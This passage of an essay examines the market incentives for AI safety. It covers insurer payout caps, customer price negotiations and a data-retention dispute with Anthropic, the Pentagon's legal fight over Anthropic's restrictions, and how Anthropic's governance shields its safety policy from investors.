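An insurer has a financial reason to prevent losses only up to the most it would have to pay. For example, a policy might pay up to $500 million for a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion and has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. A safeguard that halved that chance would prevent $50 million a year in expected harm but save the insurer only $250,000. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving as a discount, the discount would equal only 0.5 per cent of the expected harm prevented.

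### What customers obtained in 2025 and 2026

No group of businesses seems to have used a conditional pledge or a shared safety contract against a leading developer in these years. In the best-documented disputes, customers mostly acted separately, and they got the most when they asked for lower prices. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is three times the yearly cost of the safety measure in the example.

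The customers who objected to Fable 5's data retention came closest to a joint standard. Anthropic applied the retention rule on every platform that offered the model, so customers couldn't avoid it by buying through a cloud marketplace. Privacy law in effect gave banks, hospitals and law firms a shared minimum standard, so no bank had to worry that a less scrupulous one would gain an advantage by accepting the terms. The customers got the new monitoring system that Pogorelec described about five and a half months after the launch.

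This suggests a practical way to get safety measures that protect people other than the customer. If regulators required banks to buy only models that had passed an independent misuse test, the banks could demand the test together without organising themselves or trusting each other to pay.

The Pentagon has not obtained the looser restrictions it wanted from Anthropic, even though it threatened the company with much more than the loss of its Pentagon contract. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic, but in September an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

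Anthropic said that billions of dollars in revenue were at risk, so a developer that cared only about profit might well have given in. But Anthropic's legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit as well as its shareholders' interests, and according to its prospectus, the founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Investors who disliked losing customers over safety would therefore find it hard to change the policy. This arrangement would also make it easier for Anthropic to refuse customers who wanted it to be more careful.
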